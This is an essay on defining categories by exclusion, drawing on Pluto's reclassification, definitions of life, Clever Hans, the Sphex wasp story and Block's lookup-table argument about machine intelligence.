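Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, a small body between Mars and Jupiter, in 1801, and astronomers called it a planet. After a second such body, Pallas, was found the next year, William Herschel proposed putting both in a new class, the asteroids. Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018) reviewed his arguments in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* and found that most have not held up. Herschel said that asteroids have no moons, but many do. He thought they had huge atmospheres because of an observing error. He also objected that their orbits would spoil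 a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, but astronomers no longer rely on that pattern.

Scientific papers on asteroids largely stopped calling them planets only in the late 1950s. Metzger and colleagues also reject the usual account, that astronomers dropped asteroids as planets in the nineteenth century because so many turned out to share the same region. A book from 1816 lists eleven planets, including four asteroids, and in 1951 a science magazine still told readers that thousands of known planets circle the Sun. By the late 1950s, research had shown how different asteroids are physically from the large planets, and theorists of planet formation no longer had a use for classing them together.

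This history is part of an argument about Pluto. If asteroids did not lose their status as planets because they shared orbits, their reclassification is not a precedent for demoting Pluto on those grounds. The evidence from usage is less decisive than it looks, because astronomers still call asteroids "minor planets", and people can keep an old name long after they stop taking it literally. Past usage also does not settle which classification is most useful now.

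Pluto's status as a planet came into question in the 1990s, when astronomers found other icy bodies on similar orbits beyond Neptune. They did not have to decide until 2005, when the discovery of Eris was announced. Eris is slightly smaller than Pluto but, according to Caltech's *The discovery of 2003 UB313 Eris*, 27% more massive. Like Pluto, it is round, orbits the Sun beyond Neptune and has frozen methane on its surface. Any plausible physical definition of a planet that included Pluto would also include Eris. Astronomers could accept both, along with any other bodies that fit the definition, or exclude both. To keep exactly nine planets, they would have had to say that Pluto was a planet because people had always called it one.

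This was an unusual choice for the method of exclusion, which normally keeps the accepted cases fixed. Pluto had been an accepted case since 1930. A committee of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which sets astronomical names and definitions, first tried to save it by widening the category. Cowen reported in *Science News* that the committee's draft would have made twelve planets by adding Ceres, Eris and Pluto's moon Charon. The committee then revised the draft, and on 24 August 2006 the members at the IAU's meeting in Prague adopted three conditions:

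- A planet orbits the Sun.
- It is massive enough for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape.
- It has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions, so only the rule about clearing its orbit excludes it. It shares its region with many other bodies, as do Eris and Ceres, and the IAU put all three into a new class of "dwarf planets". Planets and dwarf planets are two distinct classes according to the IAU (2006) press release, so by the IAU's definition a dwarf planet is not a small planet. A proposal to define a class of "classical planets" received only 91 votes. The resolution that made Pluto a dwarf planet passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

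Metzger and colleagues object to holding any vote on the definition and would rather let a consensus form in the scientific literature, as it did over asteroids. The definition also leaves out the thousands of planets around other stars and doesn't say how clear a neighbourhood must be. In National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), the NASA scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu says that even Earth and Jupiter haven't cleared their orbits, since asteroids travel near both.

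Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, propose asking whether a body is massive enough to clear its zone, and ignoring whether it has already done so. They take the zone to extend about 3.5 times as far as the body's Hill radius, which is roughly the distance within which its gravity outweighs the Sun's. They then calculate the mass needed to clear the zone within 10 billion years and divide the body's actual mass by this figure. For bodies that orbit the Sun, the result is

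$$\Pi = \frac{807\,m}{a^{9/8}}$$

where m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (Earth's distance is 1). A body with Π above 1 can clear its zone. The table applies the formula to six bodies.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance (Earth = 1) | Π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jupiter | 318 | 5.2 | about 40,000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 807 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.52 | 54 |
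| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.77 | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.03 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 68 | 0.02 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, but its score is more than a thousand times that of Ceres. The exact cut-off therefore hardly matters in the solar system. Margot and colleagues also ran a clustering program on the scores of the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun, not counting moons. The data did not include which bodies were planets, but the program put the eight planets in one group and the other ten bodies in another.

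Margot and colleagues present this as a dispassionate result, which is only partly true. The program found the groups, but they chose what to measure, and they say that the IAU's definition motivated them to combine mass with orbit. If they had used shape, they would have found no obvious gap, because round bodies shade into irregular ones over a range in which the heaviest has about 100 times the mass of the lightest. They also checked 5,443 planets around other stars, and all of them pass easily, with the lowest scoring about 85. This is weaker support than it seems, because telescopes most easily find large planets close to their stars, which also score highest.

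The formula also makes being a planet depend on location. Pluto would qualify in Mars's orbit, with a score of about 1.1, and Mars would fail in Eris's orbit, with a score of about 0.75. Margot and colleagues reply that astronomers already classify comets and asteroids partly by where they orbit. They also offer a simpler definition that avoids the problem. It defines a planet as a body that orbits a star (or a similar body) and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Pluto is too light to meet this definition in any orbit.

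Two of the three submitted a proposal to the IAU, which did not vote on it in 2024 and can next do so in 2027. ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) reports that the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, wants Pluto to be classified as a planet again. Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, quotes the planetary scientist Paul Byrne, who thinks all the dwarf planets are planets but also says that what people call Pluto makes no difference to nature.

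Some newly discovered objects are still hard to classify. In 2026, astronomers reported a world almost as large as Jupiter, according to National Geographic. It circles a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, and the brown dwarf circles a star. Nobody is sure whether to call the new world a planet or a moon.

### Life

Attempts to define life have produced a long list of counterexamples. If anything with a metabolism is alive, meaning anything that takes in material and energy and gives off waste, then fire seems to be alive. Definitions based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. Cleland and Chyba discuss both cases and add that dismissing such a counterexample as unimportant just introduces another criterion that was not in the definition.

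The biochemist Gerald Joyce proposed that life is "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". NASA's exobiology programme, which studies the possibility of life beyond Earth, adopted this as its working definition. This definition excludes fire, which doesn't pass on inherited variations. But it also excludes most mules, which are clearly alive but are sterile and so can't take part in evolution. A defender could say that a mule is a "living entity" without being "life", but Cleland and Chyba want a reason for the distinction other than saving the definition.

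Viruses are a harder case because people disagree about whether they are alive. They evolve, but they have no metabolism of their own and multiply only inside cells, so the word "self-sustained" seems to exclude them. Yet the bacteria that cause chlamydia can't multiply outside a host cell either, and biologists count them as alive. People tend to decide whether viruses are alive based on the definition they already prefer, which makes viruses a weaker test of a definition than mules, which people agree are alive.

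The lack of a definition had practical consequences in 1976, when NASA's two Viking landers looked for life on Mars. One experiment added nutrients to soil to see whether microbes would consume them and release gas. Gas did appear, and the head of the biology team later wrote that without the other experiments, scientists would almost certainly have taken it as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists decided that chemical reactions in the soil had produced the gas. That instrument served as a test for life although nobody had designed it as one, and Cleland and Chyba report that it would probably have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil.

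Cleland and Chyba compare the search for a definition of life with an attempt to define water before anyone knew about molecules. People could have listed the features they observed, such as being wet, odourless and thirst-quenching, but they couldn't have settled which ones were essential, and some other liquid might have matched the whole list. Molecular theory made it possible to identify water as H₂O. Cleland and Chyba think biologists need a comparable theory of living systems before they can say what life is, and they leave open whether life is a natural kind at all. If it isn't, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

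They also see an obstacle that chemists did not face with water. All known life on Earth probably has a common ancestor, so biologists have, in effect, a single example to generalize from. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder explains that although all this life builds proteins from the same 20 amino acids, life elsewhere may not have to. Stipulating a definition would not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers stipulating that life consists of "carbon-based reproducing entities". This would rule out silicon-based life without any investigation, and people would still argue about the cases where the stipulation seems wrong.

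Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, thinks that waiting for a theory won't help. In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2012), he asks whose concept the definition is supposed to capture. If it is the everyday concept, he argues, the task is impossible, because psychologists have found that people don't generally sort things by necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, people recognize typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, which would be hard to explain if they checked each against the same definition. Someone could discard some of people's judgments until a definition fitted the rest, but there would be many ways to do that, and each might give a different definition.

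If the definition is meant to capture a scientific concept of life, Machery thinks it may be possible but pointless, because each science will want its own. Researchers who study the origin of life need a loose definition that covers the simplest early forms. People who write computer programs they hope are alive should want a strict one, or critics will say their programs qualified too easily. Astrobiologists have little use for a test that requires watching something evolve, because space missions are too short. Machery doubts that these groups will agree on a definition, and if they don't, nobody can say which one correctly describes what life is.

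Machery's argument about everyday concepts is a problem for the method of exclusion in general. A counterexample has to persuade someone who holds a different theory, so he reasons that it must appeal to a concept both sides share, which can only be the everyday one. The mule counterexample does appeal to the everyday concept, and Machery notes that Cleland and Chyba rely on such cases while hoping for an empirical discovery. They could answer with Putnam's account of reference, on which the mule is a sample of living things that people can pick out without a definition.

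The argument about scientific concepts is less convincing. It gives good reason to expect several definitions of life, but chemists have used two definitions of an acid for a century, and neither is pointless. The argument does undermine the hope that a single scientific definition of life will work in every field.

Primordial Scoop's *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022) discusses a weakness in Cleland and Chyba's comparison with water. It warns that replacing an everyday concept with one from a current theory assumes that the theory will not need revising. Lavoisier made that mistake when he put oxygen into the definition of acids. The post adds that the risk is greater for life because scientists understand it much less well than water.

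### Tests that agreed, and mistakes that made sense

The clearest successes came when separate measurements agreed. Density, hardness, assay and X-ray tests depend on different properties of gold, so if they agree about a sample, the agreement is unlikely to be due to a mistake in one of them. In the 1880s chemists could estimate how much of an acid had split into ions from either how well its solution conducted electricity or how far the solution's freezing point fell below that of pure water. For many solutions the two estimates roughly agreed, which was good evidence that the ions existed.

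The theories also explained why the tests sometimes failed. Tungsten atoms are about 7% lighter than gold atoms and take up about 6% less space, so the two metals have nearly the same density by coincidence. This gives chemists a reason to ignore the density test here, beyond wanting to save a definition. The theories also explain Lavoisier's mistake. The substances he burned formed acids when they combined with water, which supplied the hydrogen. Oxygen atoms also pull electrons away from the hydrogen in many acids and make it easier to lose. In the series of acids that contain hydrogen, chlorine and oxygen, those with more oxygen are stronger. Lavoisier had noticed a real link between oxygen and acidity, but he was wrong to make oxygen a requirement for acids.

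Astronomers can partly explain the line they draw around planets. Gravity explains why a few bodies dominate their orbits and the rest do not, and the two groups' scores for orbital dominance are very far apart. But a geologist who counts Pluto as a planet because it is round has not made a measurement error that gravity could explain. The geologist is interested in what a body is like, while Margot and colleagues are interested in what it does to its surroundings. Life is harder to delimit, because the Viking instruments gave conflicting evidence about life on Mars and scientists had no general theory of life for deciding which results to trust.

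A theory of intelligence would have to meet the same demand. It would have to exclude the thermostat and also explain why anyone thought of calling it intelligent. Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that could have such a theory is a separate question.

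## Clever Hans and the digger wasp: exclusion in animal psychology

Animal psychologists have no theory of intelligence comparable to the chemists' theory of gold, so many of them identify intelligence by ruling out what is not intelligent. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, write that animal intelligence is "usually defined by exclusion". Under the principle of exclusion, as they state it, behavior does not count as intelligent if simple conditioning or a hardwired action pattern can easily explain it.

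A hardwired action pattern, or innate programme, is a response that evolution has built into the animal. The simplest are reflexes, such as blinking at a puff of air. Others are longer sequences of actions that run in a fixed order once a cue sets them off. Conditioning is a form of associative learning, in which an animal learns to link things that occur together. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever will press it more often, without needing to understand how the lever works. Psychologists have usually thought that both mechanisms work well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, because an innate programme doesn't change with experience and an association takes many trials to form.

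The philosopher Marta Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, describes a raven that finds food hanging from a branch on a long string. The bird pulls up some string with its beak, holds it down with its foot, and repeats this until it can reach the food. Under the principle of exclusion, this is intelligent only if ravens aren't born with the routine and this one didn't learn it by trial and error. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that is new to the animal and works almost at once. In 2002, a New Caledonian crow called Betty seemed to show such behaviour. After her mate stole the hooked wire she needed to lift food out of a tube, she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook. Seed and colleagues say that this clearly satisfies the principle, but they grant that ordinary associative learning combined with a habit of exploring objects could also explain it.

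Aristotle's objection to defining a group by what it lacks applies to this rule, and Seed and colleagues themselves think intelligence is unlikely to be a single thing.

### The horse that did arithmetic

In 1904 a horse called Hans became famous in Berlin for answering questions. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had tutored him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans tapped out his answers with a forefoot. He seemed able to add, handle fractions, spell and know the calendar. Von Osten never charged admission, and he let other people question the horse while he was away, so fraud seemed unlikely.

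That September, thirteen men examined Hans, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They reported finding no tricks, and thought they could also exclude unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". That may well have been true, but it did not rule out signs of an unfamiliar kind.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that followed. He first tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. In one test, someone showed the horse a number card that none of the people could see. In another, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on fatigue or confusion.

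| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The comparison works like a near miss, because the horse, the task and the setting stay the same and the only difference that should matter is what the questioner knows. But keeping the questioner ignorant isn't enough. When Pfungst asked for the weekday of various dates, Hans got four out of 14 right, and the groom standing nearby turned out to know those four. When Pfungst asked about dates the groom couldn't work out, Hans failed.

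Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers to find out how. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he couldn't. With smaller blinkers, nobody had been able to tell in more than a third of the trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of these unclear trials right. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans didn't need to see the questioner. Hans was reliable up to three and a half metres from the questioner, but beyond four and a half metres he got nothing right.

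Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Anyone who questioned Hans leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this, and Pfungst only noticed that he had been giving the same signals himself after he had seen them in von Osten.

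Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he leaned forward, Hans began to tap whether or not anyone had asked him a question. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. This is stronger evidence than the test with blinkers, which showed only that Hans needed to see something. Since Pfungst could produce any answer he liked, right or wrong, arithmetic was no longer needed to explain Hans's answers.

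His account also explains why sensible people had believed in the horse. Hans tapped faster the further a questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a long answer. Admirers noticed that Hans tapped faster for large numbers and took this as a sign of intelligence. Hans was often wrong by one, as a child who miscounts would be, because the questioner's head had moved slightly too early or too late. The number 1 was one of the hardest answers to get from him, even though he could supposedly do fractions, probably because the questioner had to give the signal after a single tap. Pfungst got a correct 1 in 49% of his earlier trials and 92% of his later ones, and he credited the improvement to his own practice, not the horse's.

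Von Osten had noticed some of these oddities and had an answer for each. When Hans insisted that two times two was five, von Osten called him stubborn. When Hans failed on sums whose answer was 1, von Osten said he had expected it. Lakatos would have called these revisions degenerating.

### What the experiments excluded

Pfungst showed that Hans's answers did not come from arithmetic, reading or a knowledge of the calendar, but he acknowledged that this did not show that horses are unintelligent. He wrote that Hans was a domesticated animal who might not be typical even of horses, and that most horses spend three-quarters of their lives chained in stalls. He thought the results gave no support to Descartes's view that animals are machines.

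Pfungst's experiments don't show that a horse can't learn to count. During von Osten's lessons the pins, balls and spoken words kept changing, and only the movement of von Osten's head stayed the same. Hans got bread or a carrot for stopping when the head moved, so he had no reason to pay attention to the pins, even if he could have learned to count them. A fair test of counting would have to reward a horse for right answers from the beginning of its training, with nobody in sight who knew them. Pfungst doubted that any teaching method would have made a horse think, but he had no experiment to support this opinion.

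Hans had also learned to do something difficult. He responded in about a third of a second to movements that a committee of thirteen had looked for and missed. Under the principle of exclusion, this skill does not count as intelligence because he acquired it through associative learning.

The same reasoning applies to a chicken that played noughts and crosses against customers in some American amusement arcades from the 1970s and hardly ever lost. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose former students had founded the company that supplied the game, played one at a conference and lost. Halina explains that when a light flashed, the chicken pecked a switch, which set off a computer program that chose the move. The chicken got some grain at the end of the game. It always went first, so the best a customer could do was draw.

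No test with blinkers was needed to rule out this chicken as the player, because, according to the manufacturer's manual, electronic circuitry selected the moves. But this shows only that the chicken didn't choose the moves. A chicken that could plan three moves ahead would have looked the same in that booth, because the machine gave it nothing to choose.

### The wasp and the cricket

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had turned to writing about the brain, wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She does this each time someone moves the cricket. He added that she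 never thinks of pulling it straight in, and that on one occasion she repeated the procedure forty times.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this one of his favourite passages and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to express the worry about free will that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Other philosophers treated the story as a plain fact about wasps, and one wrote that all *Sphex* wasps fall for the trick.

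The wasp story looks like an excellent exclusion. In it, the wasp seems to act with foresight until a small change reveals a clear flaw: she doesn't notice that her routine has stopped working. She is excluded by nearly the same clause about adapting that excluded the thermostat. That clause may be a good one, but Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the people who retold the story had not checked whether wasps fail it.

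The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. In *The Hunting Wasps*, a later English translation, Fabre (1916) describes a wasp that kept repeating her routine until he gave up. All the others he tried in her colony behaved the same way, and so did the next year's generation. But in another colony some distance away, a wasp fell for the trick two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third place, the wasps were as inflexible as the first. Fabre concluded that some tribes of wasp are cleverer than others.

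The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test around 1900 on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day the wasp put the grasshopper back at the entrance and went below four times, and the fifth time she dragged it in. The next day she took it in after the Peckhams had moved it four times. On the last day she ran inside seven times before she gave up the routine. She could clearly depart from it, but she doesn't seem to have remembered from one day to the next that she had done so, which gives some support to those who call wasps rigid.

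Wooldridge did not say where he got the story. Keijzer traces it to *The Science of Life*, a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Wooldridge listed the book among his references, and its wording is very close to his. In the book, the paragraph about Fabre's wasp goes on to describe the Peckhams' wasp, which did drag her prey in. Wooldridge left out that second half. He also left out Fabre's name, so his readers, few of whom knew much about insects, had no easy way to look up the experiment.

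### What later field studies found

Biologists kept testing wasps while philosophers quoted Wooldridge, and the results, which Keijzer reviews, vary a good deal. In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends reported that a caterpillar-hunting wasp would repeat the routine up to twenty times before dragging her prey inside. In 1959 Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repeats from a related species. The largest study, by Jane Brockmann in 1985, used the same species as the Peckhams. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to 15 different places in turn. Twelve went back inside all 15 times. Ten broke the routine and took the prey in sooner, five stopped looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

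The textbook story is wrong about *Sphex* wasps in general, but it has some basis. More than a third of Brockmann's wasps were still repeating the routine when she stopped after 15 repetitions.

The biologists also found reasons for the wasp to go back in. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the burrow, which put them in position to grab the caterpillar. To skip the visit, they would have had to learn a new way of turning. Brockmann thought that prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, and that the repeated visits are almost certainly an adaptation to this. Fabre suspected that the wasp was checking for intruders, and he once caught a wasp of another species sealing up a burrow that seemed to belong to a *Sphex*. If any of these explanations is right, the wasp that repeats the visit follows a sensible policy in a situation that a human keeps resetting.

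The cricket test also covers a very small part of what these wasps do. The species Baerends studied tends several nests at once. A female visits each nest without prey, and the number of caterpillars she later brings depends on how big the larva was and how much food it had left. Baerends showed this by giving the wasps plaster nests whose contents he could change. One visit affected what a wasp did for the rest of that day and the next. Teschner watched another wasp lose her caterpillar down a steep slope six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

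The wasp is a poor excluded case, because people were agreeing about an animal that does not behave as described. This does not prove that wasps reason, and a definition of intelligence that demands flexibility loses only an illustration. But anyone applying that definition now has to say how many repetitions are too many, which was unnecessary when the wasp was said to repeat its routine endlessly.

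### Why people kept telling it

One of Keijzer's two explanations for the story's survival is that it suits opposite philosophies, so neither side had much reason to check the facts. Fabre believed that God had created each species with its instincts, and he saw in the wasp how far instinct falls short of reason. Wooldridge and Dennett thought that minds are mechanisms. They took the wasp as an example of a mechanism that can look thoughtful, which made it easier to believe that human thought is mechanical too.

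The other explanation is psychological. People quickly and without deliberation sort what they see into agents and mere objects. In a 2003 study, displays that normally looked alive to people stopped looking alive when the viewers could control them. The experimenter in the story has complete control over the wasp, and Keijzer suggests that this is why the wasp seems to turn into a machine halfway through.

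He presents these as hypotheses, and the second would need testing. His own history suggests a more ordinary reason, probably a major one, which is that nearly everyone copied the same paragraph from one book. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because in 2007 two philosophers used the wasp as an example of rigid behaviour while admitting in a footnote that recent work had questioned it. "Even if that example cannot play its role here," they wrote, "the general idea is clear enough," but if the idea is equally clear without the wasp, then the wasp was never evidence for it.

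The investigation of Hans went better than that of the wasp partly because Pfungst compared two explanations that predicted different results and claimed only what the results supported. With the wasp, people drew conclusions about her whole mind, or about insects in general, from one striking failure.

### Instinct and association in flexible behaviour

Halina accepts Keijzer's account of the wasp. She also argues that even a researcher with perfect data would learn little about intelligence by excluding instinct and association, because both help produce flexible behaviour.

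Newly hatched chicks are her main example of instinct. They have an innate tendency to approach things that move like animals and have something like a face, and they then learn what their own mother looks like. The tendency has to be loose because hens vary. Chicks later recognize their mother from new angles and against new backgrounds. In a 2016 experiment, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. The ducklings later preferred new pairs with the same relation, so they had learned "same" or "different" and not just how particular objects looked. Imprinting, the process by which young birds attach themselves to a parent, is a standard example of rigid behaviour, partly because goslings will imprint on a person. In this experiment, though, the ducklings generalized from what they had imprinted on to objects they had never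 seen.

Associative learning can also do more than link a lever to food. Some animals can learn about new combinations of sights and sounds, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. Humans rely on associative learning too. In a 2009 study, people who were better at it tended to do better on tests of general intelligence, even after the researchers controlled for working memory and processing speed.

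Even adult humans fail the principle of exclusion on a test that psychologists use on animals. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a hole. The results for apes and crows have often been inconclusive, because an animal could succeed by learning a simple rule about which way to push or pull, without understanding why food falls. Adults given the task also behaved more as if they were following a simple rule than reasoning about causes. They presumably knew that unsupported objects fall, but they didn't always use that knowledge.

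This is awkward for the principle of exclusion as a definition, because adult humans are the accepted example of intelligence. A defender could answer that humans qualify because of other things they do, such as planning a journey or proving a theorem. But this concedes that a creature can be intelligent and still solve many of its problems by instinct and association. If so, finding these mechanisms behind one performance doesn't show that the animal is unintelligent. The definition would also still exclude much of what makes humans clever.

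A defender could also point to the word "simple". Seed and colleagues exclude only what simple conditioning can easily explain, so elaborate forms of association might count as intelligent. Halina replies that she doubts anyone has a principled way to say which forms are simple. She quotes the psychologist Daniel Hanus's observation that models of association have become so varied that they could simulate almost any finding. If so, a determined sceptic could exclude every animal, including humans. Halina would drop the contrast and keep "intelligence" only as an umbrella term.

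### The case for keeping the rule

The case for the principle is that people read far too much into animals. Von Osten was honest and patient, and for four years he believed he was watching a mind grow. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, whom Halina quotes, writes that surprisingly often, behaviour that looks intelligent turns out to come from "remarkably 'stupid' mechanisms". A desert ant that has wandered hundreds of metres for food runs straight home as if it knew where the nest was. But if someone moves the ant before it sets off, it runs the same distance and direction it would have run home, then searches for the nest in the wrong place. A researcher who had to rule out simple mechanisms first would try moving the ant, which someone content to admire it might not do.

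This is a good reason to treat the principle as a burden of proof, but not as a definition. The two are easy to confuse because researchers try to rule out conditioning in both cases. A burden of proof needs a specific rival explanation. For example, if Hans is watching the questioner, he should fail when he wears blinkers. The claim that he is using some kind of association predicts hardly anything and might be impossible to rule out.

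The rule also protects against only one kind of mistake, because it makes researchers cautious about crediting an animal with intelligence but gives them no reason to be cautious about denying it. The wasp was judged unintelligent on evidence that would have been too weak to show that she was intelligent. The obvious fix is to require the same care before reaching either conclusion. For example, someone should have tested a second colony, as Fabre did, before calling the wasp a machine.

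Seed and colleagues add that many of these disputes mix up two questions, what an animal can do and how it does it. Two crows in one experiment chose tools long enough to reach their food, whether they did so by association or by a more sophisticated process. Hans, by contrast, couldn't add by any method. Researchers can often establish what an animal can do without knowing how it does it. To find out how, they need tests in which the candidate methods lead to different choices. In a redesigned trap tube, for instance, following the simple rule might send the food into the hole. An animal that lost its food there would have shown that it was using the rule, though it might still know that things fall, as the adults presumably did.

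## The lookup table that could hold a conversation

Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, and some wasps keep going back into the burrow. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose behaviour would show no such failure for an hour, and argued that it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster".

The machine holds typed conversations. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and typing takes time. Block imagines a large team of programmers who find and store every conversation in which the second party's remarks make sense. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner answers, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with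 those three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine acts as if it remembers and learns because it looks up the whole conversation so far. Someone can tell it their name and have it use the name 20 minutes later, or teach it a word game and then play. No test like the heater swap that exposes a thermostat would expose this machine within the hour. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Each stored reply therefore needs a list of times at which to print its characters, so that the machine hesitates when she would.

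The idea is older than Block's paper. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon sketched a similar machine in 1956. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the usual idea of thinking.

### The argument and the premise that rests on intuition

Block first made the definition he was attacking as strong as he could. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so as to talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a sensible reply. The definition then says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This is a performance criterion, and Block's argument against it has three premises:

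1. The machine is logically possible.
2. It has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
3. It is not intelligent.

If all three are true, the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence. The first premise requires only that the number of conversations be finite. The second holds only up to a time limit, but Block answers that humans have one too, since few could pass a test that lasted 90 years. The third rests on people's intuition, when they hear how the machine works, that it isn't intelligent. McDermott, who rejects the argument, admits that almost everyone who hears it agrees with its conclusion.

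Block tries to explain where the intuition comes from. He describes a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so that the two are playing each other. Once people know this, they stop taking his play as evidence of intelligence. The machine likewise repeats jokes that some programmer thought of. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He considers it unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. Pruss (2024) also does without the programmers. If there is a fact about what a person called Alice would say at each point in every possible conversation, then a machine that lists her answers is possible, even if nobody could ever find out what they are.

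Block concludes that intelligence needs only a weak process criterion, one that rules out at least one kind of process as the source of intelligent behaviour without specifying which process must produce it. If friendly Martians thought by quite different mechanisms from ours, he would still count them as intelligent. He doubts that all intelligent behaviour depends on a single natural kind of processing.

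The machine is an ideal near miss in its outward behavior, because its conversation matches a person's. But it doesn't reason, it has no model of the world, and only its place in a list changes as it talks. Because it differs from a person internally in so many ways, excluding it doesn't show which inner feature intelligence requires. Block calls the missing feature "richness" of information processing. He suggests that it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and says he wishes he could say more.

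### People who don't share the intuition

McDermott thinks the table might be intelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write an intelligent program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by storing results instead of working them out again. An automatic procedure that kept making such changes could eventually turn the whole program into a table. The table would hold the same conversation as the program, and no team of writers would have thought up its replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

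The argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion, because a change can preserve a program's answers without preserving how it reaches them, which is the point in dispute. A printed table of logarithms, for example, gives the right values without calculating them. A defender of Block could add that someone had to work out the stored replies, so any thinking took place then. McDermott's example is still a problem for premise 3, because someone who accepts that the original program is intelligent would have to say at which step it stopped being intelligent.

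Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects the premise. In his version, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. The first column of each sheet lists everything the body could be sensing, the second lists what the body should do in response, and the third gives the number of the next sheet to open. Pelczar argues that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, so if you believe that voles are mammals, the spreadsheet that replaces your brain believes it too.

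Agreement about the table is therefore wide but not complete, and nobody has experience of such a machine to check their intuition against. Block himself warns that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He recalls an objection to one of Block's own earlier examples, in which the philosopher William Lycan argued that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they added up to an experience.

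### How big the table would be

A conversation of 1,000 characters has about 200 words, counting both questions and answers. If each character is one of 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, but nearly all of them are gibberish. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character only doubles the number of plausible texts. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, plausible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

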